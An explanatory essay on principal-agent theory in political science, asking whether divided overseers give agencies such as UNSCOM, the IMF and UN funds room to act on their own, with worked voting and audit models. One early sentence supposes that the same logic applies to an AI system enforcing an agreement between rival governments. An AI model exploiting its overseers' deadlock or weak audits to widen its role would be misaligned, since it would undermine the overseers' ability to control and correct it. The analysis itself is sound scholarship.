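# Multiple and Collective Principals as a Source of Institutional Autonomy

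## What it means to answer to several principals

Most international organizations work for many governments, which often want different things. Some political scientists argue that this gives an organization freedom. If its overseers cannot agree on what it should do, they may not be able to agree on how to stop it, so it can follow its own judgement and perhaps take on new tasks. Other scholars expect divided governments to underfund an organization, restrict it or close it. The dispute concerns bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Commission and the UN's weapons inspectors. It would also apply to an AI system that rival governments put in charge of enforcing an agreement between them.

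People on both sides use the vocabulary of principal–agent theory, which political scientists borrowed largely from economics. A principal is an actor that grants authority to another and can withdraw or change the grant. An agent is the person, organization or machine that acts on that authority. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. Because a principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it, the US Congress is not the president's principal merely because it can impeach the president. It becomes one when it lets the president write environmental rules on its behalf and keeps the right to end the arrangement. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, adds that a grant nobody can take back is abdication rather than delegation.

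Governments delegate to get things they would struggle to get alone. At the end of the 1990–1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq was destroying its banned weapons, but Iraq would not have American troops on its soil. Both accepted UN inspectors, and according to Tierney, this helped prevent a return to fighting that neither side wanted. Governments also delegate to settle disputes, make treaty promises more believable and pool money. The World Bank's main lending arm borrows on capital markets against its members' subscriptions and lends the money cheaply. It lent about $10.5 billion in 2001. But as Milner (2006) points out in *Why Multilateralism?*, a government that sends aid this way loses some control over its foreign policy, which it could have kept by using its own aid agency.

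Principals can control an agent by issuing instructions, demanding reports, setting its budget and choosing its leadership. They can also override the agent by reversing something it has done. In *Delegation to International Organizations*, a study of environmental reform at the World Bank, Nielson and Tierney (2003) argue that states can use such tools to rein in errant organizations.

The tools principals use to control an agent all have drawbacks. Kiewiet and McCubbins, who studied how the US Congress delegates, distinguish monitoring by "police patrols", in which the principal runs its own spot checks, from monitoring by "fire alarms", in which it waits for people the agent has harmed to complain. Both kinds are expensive and agents can manipulate them, according to adambrown.info's notes on their book *The Logic of Delegation*. Reporting can also make the agent's work worse, a problem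 Honig (2019) examines in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, an article on foreign aid. Budget cuts hurt the projects the principals like as well as the ones they don't. Hawkins and colleagues count both the expense of supervision and the harm from disobedience as "agency losses", so supervising even a perfectly loyal agent produces some.

### Discretion, autonomy and slack

Discretion is the freedom principals deliberately give an agent by setting the goal and letting the agent choose the means. Autonomy is the range of actions an agent can take without anyone stopping or reversing them, whether or not anyone granted that freedom. Agency slack is conduct by the agent that its principals did not want. The agent may shirk, doing less work than it should, or push policy towards its own preferences, which Hawkins and colleagues call slippage.

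The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, had discretion and autonomy, and it also showed agency slack. The Security Council created it in 1991 to check that Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The founding resolution gave the inspectors discretion by letting them pick additional sites. UNSCOM then set up an intelligence-analysis unit over the objections of the US representative and, in 1995, a unit to search for concealed weapons over the objections of Russia. It had autonomy because neither government could reverse these decisions, which would have taken nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. American intelligence officers were also travelling with the inspection teams and planting listening devices, which the Council had never authorized, and Tierney classes this as agency slack.

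Hawkins and colleagues use the Iraq inspectors to make nearly the opposite point, even though Tierney is an author of both works. They write that the inspectors had large discretion but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members kept pressing them for particular results. The two works seem to differ on whether pressure counts as control. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive, but UNSCOM would not soften its methods without an instruction from the Council as a whole. An agent that can resist such complaints has autonomy in the sense that matters here, so the later account of those disputes is more convincing. The listening devices are harder for that account to explain, because they show that one determined member could use the agency for its own purposes without winning a vote. Tierney concedes that an approach based only on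 formal lines of authority misses this.

### One board or many donors

Member states can oversee an agent in different ways. In *Who Delegates?*, a chapter on development aid, Lyne, Nielson and Tierney (2006) distinguish three kinds of principal, and Tierney repeats the distinction in the article on Iraq. A single principal is one actor giving orders to one agent. A collective principal consists of several actors who must agree, usually by a vote, before instructing the agent as one. Multiple principals each have a separate arrangement with the same agent, and each can change that arrangement without asking the others.

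The IMF's Executive Board is a collective principal. Every member country has a governor on the Fund's highest body, the Board of Governors. According to the IMF's *Governance Structure* page, the Board of Governors has delegated most of its powers to the Executive Board but kept a few, such as approving increases in quotas, the members' financial stakes in the Fund. The staff answer to the Executive Board as a body, so a government that dislikes a loan cannot order them to drop it and has to find allies on the Board.

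The number of allies a member needs depends on the voting rule, and the rules vary a great deal. Changing the founding articles of the IMF or the World Bank requires 85 percent of the votes, and when Tierney wrote, only the United States held more than 15 percent, enough to block a change alone. Ordinary decisions by the World Bank's board required a simple majority of shares, which as few as eight of the 181 countries represented there could supply. NATO's council needs unanimity. So some collective principals can change an agent's orders fairly easily and others hardly ever can, even if their members disagree to the same degree.

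The length of the chain of delegation also matters. Voters choose governments, governments send representatives to a board, and the board directs the staff. In *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, a chapter in a book of studies on how the IMF is run, Martinez-Diaz notes that people at each level tend to follow whoever is directly above them, so a longer chain makes slack more likely.

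Suppose Norway pays a UN agency to build schools in one country and Japan pays the same agency to install flood warnings in another. The agency has multiple principals because each donor has its own agreement with it, and Japan can end its grant without Norway's consent. This is earmarked funding, which is voluntary money restricted to a purpose, project or country that the donor names. Graham (2015), in *Money and Multilateralism*, argues that such funding moves authority from the collective body to individual donors, and that the UN has come to rely on it disproportionately. Agencies funded this way usually have a governing board as well, so they answer to a collective principal and to multiple principals at the same time. The European Commission also has two principals, the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and the Parliament has used its separate power to force the commissioners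 to resign as a group.

Disagreement affects the agent differently in the two settings. If the members of a collective principal cannot agree, the agent's existing orders stand, and a frustrated member has no formal way to change them. Separate donors can each act even when they disagree, so Norway can punish the agency while Japan rewards it. Any freedom the agency gains must come from something other than deadlock, such as contradictory demands or donors who each leave the supervising to the others. An argument about deadlocked boards therefore does not automatically apply to an agency with many donors, even though both have "several principals".

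Writers on the subject often blur the distinction between multiple and collective principals. *Studies of IMF Governance* opens with the problem of "multiple principals" in international organizations, while Martinez-Diaz's chapter in the book describes their member states as a "collective principal". The term "common agency" is more confusing because it has two established meanings. Economists use it for one agent whose principals set their incentives separately. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) explicitly exclude collective decisions. A company's stockholders may disagree about its aims, but they have a procedure for settling the managers' pay together, so the ordinary model with one principal applies to them. Some political scientists also use "common agency" for collective principals. Nielson and Tierney call common agency a standing problem in the study of international organizations, and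 Tierney puts both types under that heading. A theorem about common agency from economics probably does not apply to the IMF's Executive Board.

Economists also define a principal more broadly, so that anyone who can change an agent's incentives may count, including campaign donors and interest groups. Hawkins and colleagues reject this definition because it would make principals of almost any two people who deal with each other. They treat lobbyists and the press as third parties, who may have a lot of influence but cannot grant authority or take it away.

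### From disagreement to a larger role

The central claim about divided overseers has four steps:

1. The overseers want different things from the agent. (Political scientists call the size of the gap preference heterogeneity.)
2. Because of this, no group of them large enough to act can agree on a sanction, a new instruction or an override.
3. The agent can therefore act without anyone stopping it.
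4. Its role may then grow beyond the tasks and powers it first had, which is mandate expansion.

It is a plausible chain, and each link can break.

Governments whose preferences differ too much may never create the agent. Hawkins and colleagues expect that, for a given set of benefits, delegation becomes less likely as preferences diverge. The organizations available for study are then mostly those whose members agreed about something important at the start, as the Security Council did on Iraq in 1991.

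Principals can sometimes reach a decision even when they disagree. Where a simple majority is enough, the minority's objections do not protect the agent. An agent is safe from reversal only if its decision lies in what voting theorists call the core, the set of decisions that no sufficiently large coalition would agree to replace. Opponents can also strike a bargain. In December 1999 the United States and Britain accepted looser sanctions on Iraq in return for new inspections, and in the same resolution the Council abolished UNSCOM and set up a successor under closer supervision. A powerful government may also get its way without a vote. *Principles or Principals?* (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney 2011) reviews a long line of research in which the United States often dictates or shapes what the international lenders do. Rich countries can also exert control through funding. *Power, Control,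 and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (Graham and Serdaru) shows that in UN climate funds, where poorer countries have an equal say on the governing bodies, wealthy states pushed for permissive rules on earmarking and so kept control over where the funds went.

Even a real deadlock frees the agent only if the default outcome, meaning what happens if the principals take no decision, leaves the agent in place. A mandate that runs until somebody ends it will therefore survive a deadlock, but not one that lapses without a vote to renew it. The agent may also need its principals' active help. In late 1998 Iraq was obstructing the UNSCOM inspectors, and the Council was too divided to back them with force. The inspectors left, and Iraq would not let them return. The split that had earlier kept Russia and France from restraining UNSCOM also prevented the United States and Britain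 from rescuing it through the Council.

An agent with room to act may not use it to grow. It might instead shirk or carry on as before. UNSCOM largely carried on as before in 1998, when it exercised autonomy without gaining new powers by falling back on its original mandate to resist French and Russian demands.

An organization can also grow without disagreement among its principals, because they want it to. In August 1991 the Security Council voted to let UNSCOM's inspectors fly freely through Iraq's airspace, which is an example of principal-driven expansion. The concealment unit of 1995 is an example of agent-driven expansion, because UNSCOM created it by reading its own mandate broadly. Only agent-driven expansion supports the central claim.

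Some cases fall in between. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a three-year pilot. Marcoux and colleagues describe how the participating governments set broad goals, left questions such as their own decision rules unsettled, and let the World Bank and two UN agencies interpret the mandate. This freedom was discretion, since the governments had granted it, but they granted so much partly because they had put off arguments they could not resolve. In 1994 the governments rewrote the fund's rules, even though donor and recipient countries wanted different things from it, and gave authority to a council of member states that approves individual projects. The new rules changed less than agency theory suggests they should have. Marcoux and colleagues expected the World Bank, the donors' favourite, to lose money and projects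 once developing countries had more formal power, but they found no substantial decline in its role.

The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart because, in both cases, an agent may do something new and nobody reverses it. The overseers may be deadlocked, they may be content, or they may not care enough to act. UNSCOM's intelligence-analysis unit is an example. Tierney reports that the United States objected to the unit and found no support from other Council members, which could mean either that the Council was deadlocked or that most of it liked the unit. The quarrels of 1998 are better evidence of deadlock. Two permanent members wanted the inspectors to change their behaviour, but could not get this without the agreement of the United States and Britain, which did not want inspections softened.

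## Voting models: which decisions divided overseers cannot reverse

When the Security Council left an UNSCOM decision standing, outsiders could not easily tell whether its members were deadlocked or content with it. Political scientists who build formal models avoid this problem by assuming they know what every member wants, and can then work out which decisions a divided group could not reverse.

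In the simplest of these models, policies lie along a line. For a weapons inspectorate, 0 might mean no inspections at all and 10 might mean surprise visits to any site at any hour. Each government has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. The agent has an ideal point too, and it moves first by choosing a policy. The governments then either keep that policy or vote to replace it. The policies they would not replace make up the core. An agent that knows the governments' ideal points and the voting rule can work out the core in advance and choose the policy in it that it likes best.

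This reasoning comes from the study of US federal agencies. In a 1987 article, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that politicians use administrative procedures to keep an agency faithful to the coalition that created it. Their 1989 article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, allowed for disagreement within the coalition. A US law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If an agency departs from the deal those three struck but stays within the area enclosed by their ideal points, at least one of them will prefer the new policy and refuse to restore the old one. *The Core of the Constitution* (Hammond and Miller 1987) had already shown that two chambers and a presidential veto tend to make policies stable, and that Congress's power to override the veto tends to undermine this stability. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) combined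 the two lines of work in a model where an agency's autonomy depends on the size of the core.

### Five states and an ambitious agent

Suppose five states sit at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the agent wants 8. Its mandate continues until the states change it.

If replacing a policy takes all five votes, the agent gets a policy of 8. The state at 9 will not vote for anything below 8, and the other four will not vote for anything above it.

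If four votes are enough, the states at 2, 4, 5 and 6 can act without the state at 9. All four prefer 7 to 8, so they can overturn a policy at 8. The agent can get 6, because the state at 6 has no reason to go lower and the other three cannot act without it. With a simple majority of three, the states at 2, 4 and 5 can lower the policy to 5. It stays there because only two states want it lower and only two want it higher.

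| Votes needed to override | Policies in the core | Agent gets | Agent gets if the state at 9 moves to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2 to 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Four | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 5 only | 5 | 5 |

The last column shows what happens when the most enthusiastic state moderates its views. The states are now closer together on average, but the agent is worse off only under unanimity. Under the other two rules nobody needed that state's vote, so its position doesn't matter. If that state stays at 9 and the state at 6 moves to 5 instead, the change is smaller, but the agent loses a full point under the four-vote rule because that state's vote had kept the policy at 6.

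The agent's autonomy therefore depends on the distance between the states whose votes decide. *Veto Games*, a paper on vetoes in the US Congress, uses the same simplification, because on a single dimension only two or three "pivotal" members of the legislature need attention. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that giving a veto to someone whose views lie between those of existing veto holders changes nothing, which he calls absorption. Adding fifty states between 2 and 9, each with a veto, would leave the agent as free as before. A researcher who compares organizations by the size of their membership, or by members' average disagreement, could thus find no link with autonomy even if the theory were correct.

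The agent's preferences also matter. If it had wanted 5 all along, it would have got 5 under every rule, and its conduct would not have shown how much freedom it had.

An agent that tries for too much can also end up with less than it could have had. Suppose four votes are enough to replace the agent's decision, and the agent tries for 8. If the state at 4 writes the replacement, it can propose something just above 4. The state at 6 is slightly closer to that than to 8, so it votes yes, as do the states at 2 and 5. The agent ends up near 4 when it could have had 6. An agent unsure of where its overseers stand therefore has reason to stay well inside the core, and a cautious one may use much less freedom than the voting rule allows.

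Tsebelis points out that when a rule requires a majority of all members, absences raise the share of those present who must agree. If a quarter of the members are absent, the rest need a two-thirds majority. The same arithmetic applies to the Security Council, where a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen. If four members abstain, nine of the other eleven must agree, so members with no strong view can protect an agent by abstaining almost as well as its supporters can by voting against a reversal.

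Changing the voting threshold can also change what a group achieves, even when its members' views stay the same. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Community, whose governments had long decided by unanimity in practice. After they agreed in 1987 to use qualified majorities, they completed the single market within about five years. An agent that had relied on one friendly government to block any reversal of its decisions would have lost that protection.

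Some evidence suggests that real agencies behave as the models predict. Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, studied enforcement by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces. The level of enforcement mostly followed shifts in what the elected institutions wanted. The agency's autonomous choices depended on how far apart those institutions' preferences were, though the strength of both effects varied with the preferences of officials inside the agency. The agency was therefore both controlled and autonomous, like the agent in the worked example, who is free to act within a range set by the overseers. But this is one domestic agency whose overseers hold clear constitutional vetoes. Those conditions are close to ideal for the theory, and many international boards operate under quite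 different ones.

The models also usually ignore the effort of an override, when in practice somebody has to notice the problem, draft a proposal and round up votes. Suppose all five states prefer a policy at 5, but each finds replacing a policy as burdensome as accepting one that is a point away. The agent can then choose 6 without being overridden, even though the states all agree. Preference intensity matters here, because states that care more about each point will tolerate a smaller deviation. The models also focus on votes, but some overseers have other powers. McCubbins and colleagues note that a US president can fire the heads of agencies and issue executive orders without the consent of Congress. They also assume that the politicians and the agency deal with each other only once. An agent that needs a favour from the same governments next year might give up a policy that nobody could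 have reversed.

### When doing nothing ends the mandate

So far we have assumed that the agent's policy stands if the states fail to act. Now suppose that the mandate lapses to 0 unless all five states accept the agent's proposal, which they can't amend.

The states are still at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the agent still wants 8. The state at 2 is two points from 0 and six points from 8, so it would rather have no inspections than the agent's favourite policy. The most it will accept is 4, which is no worse for it than 0. The other states would all accept more, but the state at 2 would not, so the agent gets 4.

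Unanimity is the best rule for the agent under the continuing mandate but the worst under the lapsing mandate. If four votes are enough for renewal, the agent no longer needs the state at 2. The next most reluctant state, at 4, will accept anything up to 8, so the agent gets the 8 it wants. The result is the same if three votes are enough. A high threshold protects the default outcome, whether or not that outcome favors the agent.

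The agent's limit now depends on how much the most reluctant state minds a lapse. If that state were at 3 rather than 2, it would accept up to 6. An agent can therefore have wide latitude even under unanimous renewal if its disappearance would hurt every member, but it is at risk if any member would not mind losing it. Russia was such a member in 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea.

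The result also depends on who makes the offer. If the state at 2 made it, it would propose 2, and the other four would accept because 2 is closer than 0 to what they want. The agent gets 4 because it makes the offer itself. Tsebelis finds the same advantage in ordinary lawmaking, where whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick its favorite of the policies the other side would accept.

Many organizations face both kinds of vote, one on whether to stop the agent and another on whether to renew its mandate or pay for its next operation. A government that can't win the first vote may wait for the second.

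### Two issues at once

An inspectorate might decide how severely to punish violations as well as how often to inspect. When policies differ in two ways, each is a point on a map rather than on a line, and under simple majority rule there may be no core.

In this example, three states disagree about the level of inspection and the severity of penalties, written as pairs in that order. State A wants (0, 0), state B wants (10, 0) and state C wants (5, 8). Any two of them can replace a policy. The table shows how far each of three possible policies is from what each state wants, so lower numbers are better.

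| Policy | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 6.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| (7, 4) | 8.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

If the agent chooses (6, 1), A and C would both prefer (3, 3). But B and C prefer (7, 4) to (3, 3), and A and B prefer (6, 1) to (7, 4), completing a cycle. None of these three policies is safe, and no other policy is either.

These states disagree a good deal, yet there is always a majority that would overturn what the agent has done. This counts against the claim that disagreement protects an agent. Tsebelis generalizes the point, arguing that under majority rule some alternative could almost always defeat the existing policy.

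The power to reverse an agency's decision may do the overseers little good, though. McCubbins and colleagues describe a three-member legislature in which only one member, acting as the committee, can propose laws. The committee bargains with a second member and passes a law, but the agency does something different. The best bill the committee can then pass may be one it negotiates with the third member. That bill would replace the agency's policy, but the agency would still have broken up the coalition that gave it its orders, and both members of that coalition could be worse off than under their original bargain. They may have no way to restore that bargain by voting, even if they see exactly what the agency did.

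Even when there is no core, the range of likely outcomes is limited. Tsebelis shows that when a group has many members and an existing policy lies near the centre of their views, the policies that could defeat it by majority vote also lie near the centre. An agent that answers to a large board and makes moderate choices should therefore expect only small corrections.

Higher voting thresholds restore the core. The cycle among A, B and C arises only because no state belongs to all three majorities. With two issues, a threshold above two-thirds ensures that any three winning coalitions share a member, so some policies are always safe. Vetoes also restore the core. If A, B and C each held a veto, all three policies in the table would be safe, because each lies inside the triangle formed by the states' ideal points. For the same reason, disagreement among the Security Council's five permanent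 members is likely to protect a much wider range of decisions than disagreement on a board that votes by simple majority.

But even with vetoes, an agent can lose its protection if governments can trade concessions on a second issue. Suppose two governments each hold a veto over both inspections and sanctions. One wants 0 on both issues and the other wants 10 on both. The inspectors have set inspections at 8. If the governments vote on inspections alone, they can't agree on any change. But if sanctions stand at 2, both governments would prefer a package that sets inspections and sanctions at 5. The Council's December 1999 bargain, which ended UNSCOM, was a trade of this kind.

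McCubbins and colleagues offer American air pollution law as a case in which overseers could not restore their original policy. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, federal courts read the law as requiring regulators to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. On this account, lawmakers had not expected that reading, but the positions of the House, the Senate and the president kept them from agreeing to undo much of it. (Tsebelis applies the same logic to courts generally, and other researchers have tested it on European judges.) To guard against further surprises, Congress in 1977 made the Environmental Protection Agency keep a fuller written record and explain more clearly what it intended and why.

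### Writing the mandate with deadlock in mind

Governments that foresee they won't be able to stop an agent later can give it less authority when they create it. Hawkins and colleagues expect divided governments to delegate less for this reason. Their prediction is probably the best theoretical objection to the idea that division creates autonomy.

Suppose the five states are still negotiating the treaty that will create the inspectorate, all five must sign, and without a treaty there are no inspections. If overriding the agent will require a unanimous vote, the state at 2 expects the agent to set inspections at 8 and would rather have no treaty. Even a simple-majority rule would not win its support, because the agent would still set inspections at 5. The state will sign only if the treaty caps inspections at 4 or lower. If a cap of 4 holds, the agent sets inspections at 4 and gains nothing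 from the states' later deadlock.

In *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) similarly model a law as an upper limit on what a bureaucrat may do. A higher limit gives the bureaucrat more discretion, and a politician who expects trouble can set it lower. Whether we should expect divided governments to produce tightly bound agents depends first on whether anyone will enforce the limit.

A cap on the agent works only if it can be enforced without a fresh agreement among the states. Suppose the agent goes to 8 in spite of a cap of 4. If stopping it takes another unanimous vote, the state at 9 will block the vote and the cap will have no effect. A court could instead strike down the excess, or the budget rules could forbid spending on anything above the cap. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet give another reason to doubt caps, in a model of a society split between two factions. They find that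 narrow mandates are credible if the policymaker's bias comes from time inconsistency, meaning a temptation to abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out, but not if the policymaker simply has different preferences, as an agent that wants 8 does.

Governments also have to know what to write down. McCubbins and colleagues regard a precise law as the best remedy when politicians can say in advance what they want the agency to achieve. Politicians can't do this if the right policy depends on technical knowledge that they lack or that keeps changing. For example, governments that set up an inspectorate to find hidden weapons can't specify the hiding places in the treaty.

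In such cases politicians can control the agency's procedures instead. They can make it announce planned decisions, hear objections and publish its evidence. They can also decide who carries the burden of proof. For example, American drug companies must show that a drug is safe before they sell it, while regulators must show that a chemical is dangerous before they ban it. McCubbins and colleagues argue that delay helps politicians because it gives them time to act while the old policy is still in force. Once the agency has changed the policy, some of them may prefer the new one.

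A rule of prior approval goes further because it changes the default. If UNSCOM's founding resolution had required the Council to approve new units in advance, Russia could have vetoed the concealment unit of 1995, even if every government's preferences had been the same. But such a rule also lets any permanent member hold up useful work, so governments that want a strong inspectorate have good reason to resist it.

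Precautions work less well against disagreements that arise later. Governments that are divided before they sign can more easily insist on a narrow mandate, because each can still walk away. Once they have agreed to a broad mandate, division makes it harder to narrow. The Security Council wrote UNSCOM's mandate while its members still largely agreed, and by 1998 Russia and France could not get the new decision they needed to narrow it.

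This difference in timing may partly explain why research on the United States has not settled whether Congress delegates more when the same party controls it and the presidency. Studies have had mixed results, according to Wikisum's notes on Volden's 2002 article *A formal model of the politics of delegation*. One might expect more delegation under unified control because Congress then has less to fear from the agencies.

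Divided governments that foresee gridlock can choose to give agencies more freedom. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) models a fixed law whose effects can change as the world does. A legislature that needs a large majority to act may be unable to keep the law up to date. In the model, combining a high voting threshold with an autonomous agency can limit the damage, because the agency adjusts the policy when the legislature can't. The agency's freedom is discretion, granted by politicians who knew they would get stuck.

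This makes the theory harder to test by comparing organizations. If the most divided governments also write the strictest mandates, their agents may appear no freer than other agents, even though deadlock would have given them more freedom under looser mandates. A fairer test would follow a single organization whose mandate stayed the same while its members grew more divided, and check whether it began doing things they would once have stopped.

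## Incentive models: who pays for oversight when several benefit

Donors with separate agreements never have to vote on what an agency does, so the voting models are of little use for understanding them. Economists' models of common agency cover these donors and, unlike the voting models, take into account that principals often don't know what an agent is doing and that finding out costs money.

Suppose one government gives an inspectorate $10,000 in extra support for every violation it reports, while an ally of the accused state withdraws $8,000 for each one. The inspectorate cares about the total, so each report earns it only $2,000. In *Common Agency* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston build a general model on this kind of addition. Each principal can offset the others' offers and set the total it wants. Since they can all do this, the offers are stable only when no principal would gain by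 changing the total.

In a stable outcome, the principals together pay as little as possible for what the agent does, but the agent may do too little. If nobody can observe the agent's effort, each principal typically weighs only its own share of the gain from extra effort against the whole extra cost of inducing it. Suppose an improvement is worth 10 to five principals who benefit equally, and inducing it takes 4 in additional rewards. Each principal would gain only 2, so none will pay the 4, and the improvement won't happen. According to Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Dixit (1996) used a model of this type in *The Making of Economic Policy* to explain why public agencies seldom work under strong financial incentives.

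Separate offers do no harm if the agent doesn't mind risk, if it doesn't care which action it takes, or if it would have chosen the principals' favourite action anyway. In these cases, a united group would also have lost nothing by being unable to observe the agent's effort. When separate offers do cause a loss, Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the principals pay an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. A pooled donor fund might serve as the intermediary, but the remedy fails if donors can still make their own deals with the agency.

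Competition between principals can also make an agent richer. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, a 1997 article by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, everyone has complete information and the agent chooses an efficient action. But when interest groups compete for government transfers, the government captures all the available gain. Rival donors could lose out to their agent in the same way. *Incentives in Common Agency* (2001) proposes a scheme of contingent monitoring that can strengthen incentives even if the principals disagree about how an agent should divide its effort between tasks. The scheme depends on a condition on how the agent's attitude to risk changes with its wealth.

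### Two overseers who want the same thing

Gailmard's model removes disagreement altogether. Two legislative committees both value a project that an agency carries out. The project has an underlying cost, which the agency can't control, and the agency can reduce the final bill through effort. Both committees see the bill, but only the agency knows how much of it was unavoidable. Events then run in this order:

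1. The agency learns the underlying cost.
2. Each committee decides separately whether to buy an audit. An audit either reveals the underlying cost, with a fixed probability, or reveals nothing.
3. Both committees see the results of any audit, whoever paid for it.
4. Each committee offers the agency rewards or penalties that depend on the final bill.
5. The agency decides how much effort to make.

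The rewards in step 4 are things a single committee controls, such as favours or an embarrassing public hearing. They do not include budgets, because a legislature gives an agency only one budget.

Without a successful audit, an agency with low underlying costs can pretend that they are high and collect a reward for hard work it hasn't done. To make this less tempting, principals ask for less effort from an agency that reports high costs. Write θ for the underlying cost, ξ for the saving the agency makes and e(ξ) for the burden of making it. The committees bear shares s₁ and s₂ of the bill. F is the probability that the underlying cost is θ or lower, and f is the density at θ. Effort then satisfies one of these conditions:

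- Informed principals: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂
- One uninformed principal: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − (F/f)e″(ξ)
- Two uninformed principals: e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − 2(F/f)e″(ξ)

The subtracted term is the effort that principals give up to discourage pretending. It doubles with two principals because each cuts its demands without considering the harm to the other.

For example, suppose the underlying cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million to $10.5 million, the committees together pay the whole bill, and the agency's burden is half the square of the saving in millions. If the true cost is $10.3 million, informed principals get a saving of $1 million, a single uninformed principal gets $700,000, and two uninformed principals get $400,000.

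The agency doesn't profit from this loss of control. Its surplus, meaning its rewards minus the burden of its effort, comes from being able to pass for a costlier agency, which is worth less when the committees ask so little of costlier agencies. In the example, the surplus falls from $120,000 under one uninformed principal to $40,000 under two. Gailmard adds that two principals will also abandon some projects that one would have carried out. The agency's reduced effort is a form of slack, namely shirking, and doesn't support the idea that having several overseers leads to mandate expansion.

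If an audit succeeds, the two committees get the same effort from the agency as a single, fully informed principal would. The agency's effort therefore depends on whether anyone will pay for the audit.

### A better audit can leave the overseers worse off

Suppose each of two overseers gains 10 if at least one audit succeeds, and an audit costs its buyer 2. If each audit independently has a 72 percent chance of success, a second audit raises the chance of at least one success from 72 to about 92 percent. That increase is worth just over 2 to the overseer who buys the second audit, so each overseer buys one, and their combined net gain is about 14.4.

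If a better method raises the success rate to 73 percent, the first audit is more likely to work, so the second adds slightly less. The second audit is then worth 1.97 to its buyer, just under its price of 2, so one overseer stops paying. The two overseers together net 12.6, even though a second audit would have been worth nearly 4 to them combined. The chance that the agency keeps its secret rises from 8 to 27 percent.

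The overseer who stops paying nets 7.3 instead of 7.2. The other's net drops from 7.2 to 5.3, but it keeps auditing because otherwise there would be no audit at all. The loss occurs only as the success rate crosses this threshold. Further improvements raise the pair's combined net again, but it doesn't return to 14.4 until the rate reaches about 82 percent.

Free-riding also depends on the price of oversight. In the next table, each overseer's gain stays at 10 and the success rate is fixed at 80 percent.

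| Price of an audit | Audits the overseers buy | Audits that would be best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.2 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 16 | 0 | 0 |

At three of these five price levels, separate overseers do exactly what a united pair would. Gailmard therefore claims only that legislatures neglect oversight at some prices. This range of prices widens as audits become more accurate, because a more accurate audit gives a larger benefit to the overseer who didn't pay. It also widens if oversight becomes a bigger part of each committee's job, so setting up special oversight committees may not help.

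Cheaper audits are a safer remedy than more accurate ones. At a success rate of 73 percent, cutting the price from 2 to 1.9 makes the second overseer willing to pay again. Gailmard suggests that Congress may have had this problem in mind in 1946, when it greatly expanded committee staff. Private rewards also help. If the buyer of an audit gets publicity worth 1, both overseers will pay the original price. *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making* (Gailmard 2002), which presents an earlier version of the model, concludes that principals may benefit from limiting how well their own oversight works.

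The number of overseers matters too. Suppose ten governments share the total gain of 20 equally. An audit with a 73 percent chance of success is worth about 1.5 to each of them, so nobody will pay 2 for it, although it is worth 14.6 to the group. But if one government's stake is 11 and each of the others' is 1, the government with the largest stake will pay for an audit by itself. We should expect agencies with many small donors to escape scrutiny more often than agencies with one dominant donor, even if the donors all want the same thing.

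This makes the central claim about divided overseers harder to test. If a researcher finds that agencies with more donors have more slack, the cause could be disagreement among the donors, or free-riding among donors who agree. A convincing study would have to measure both the number of donors and how far apart their preferences are.

### When overseers share the bill

Separate principals can also monitor too much. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, study two investors who fund one entrepreneur. Only the entrepreneur knows how much profit the business made. The investors can ask for repayments and pay for monitoring, which recovers a share of the profit. They offer a menu in which an entrepreneur who claims low profit and repays less faces more monitoring.

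If the investors act as one, they increase monitoring until the cost of a little more equals the extra income it lets them extract. If they instead share a monitor and split its cost equally, but negotiate repayments separately, each pays only half the cost of extra monitoring. They therefore increase it until a little more costs twice as much as it would at the level merged investors would choose. Each investor also tries to exploit the other by accepting a lower repayment in return for more monitoring, which can make profits look low to its partner, who then asks for less. In equilibrium neither is fooled, and both investors and the entrepreneur end up worse off than if the investors had merged.

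The result changes if each investor does its own monitoring and can't see how much the other does. Each leaves some of the work to the other, and above a certain profit level neither monitors at all and both accept a fixed repayment, as a lender does. Many equilibria are possible, because an investor who expects its partner to do little will also do little. In some equilibria, the investors monitor less than merged investors would at every profit level below the maximum. The entrepreneur always keeps more than under the shared monitor, except when profit is at its minimum.

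Less monitoring isn't necessarily bad overall. Profit is fixed in this model, so monitoring only moves money from the entrepreneur to the investors and uses some of it up in the process. If we count the entrepreneur's income as well as the investors', the equilibrium with the least monitoring is the best. This conclusion wouldn't hold for a weapons inspectorate whose undetected mistakes harm people outside the arrangement.

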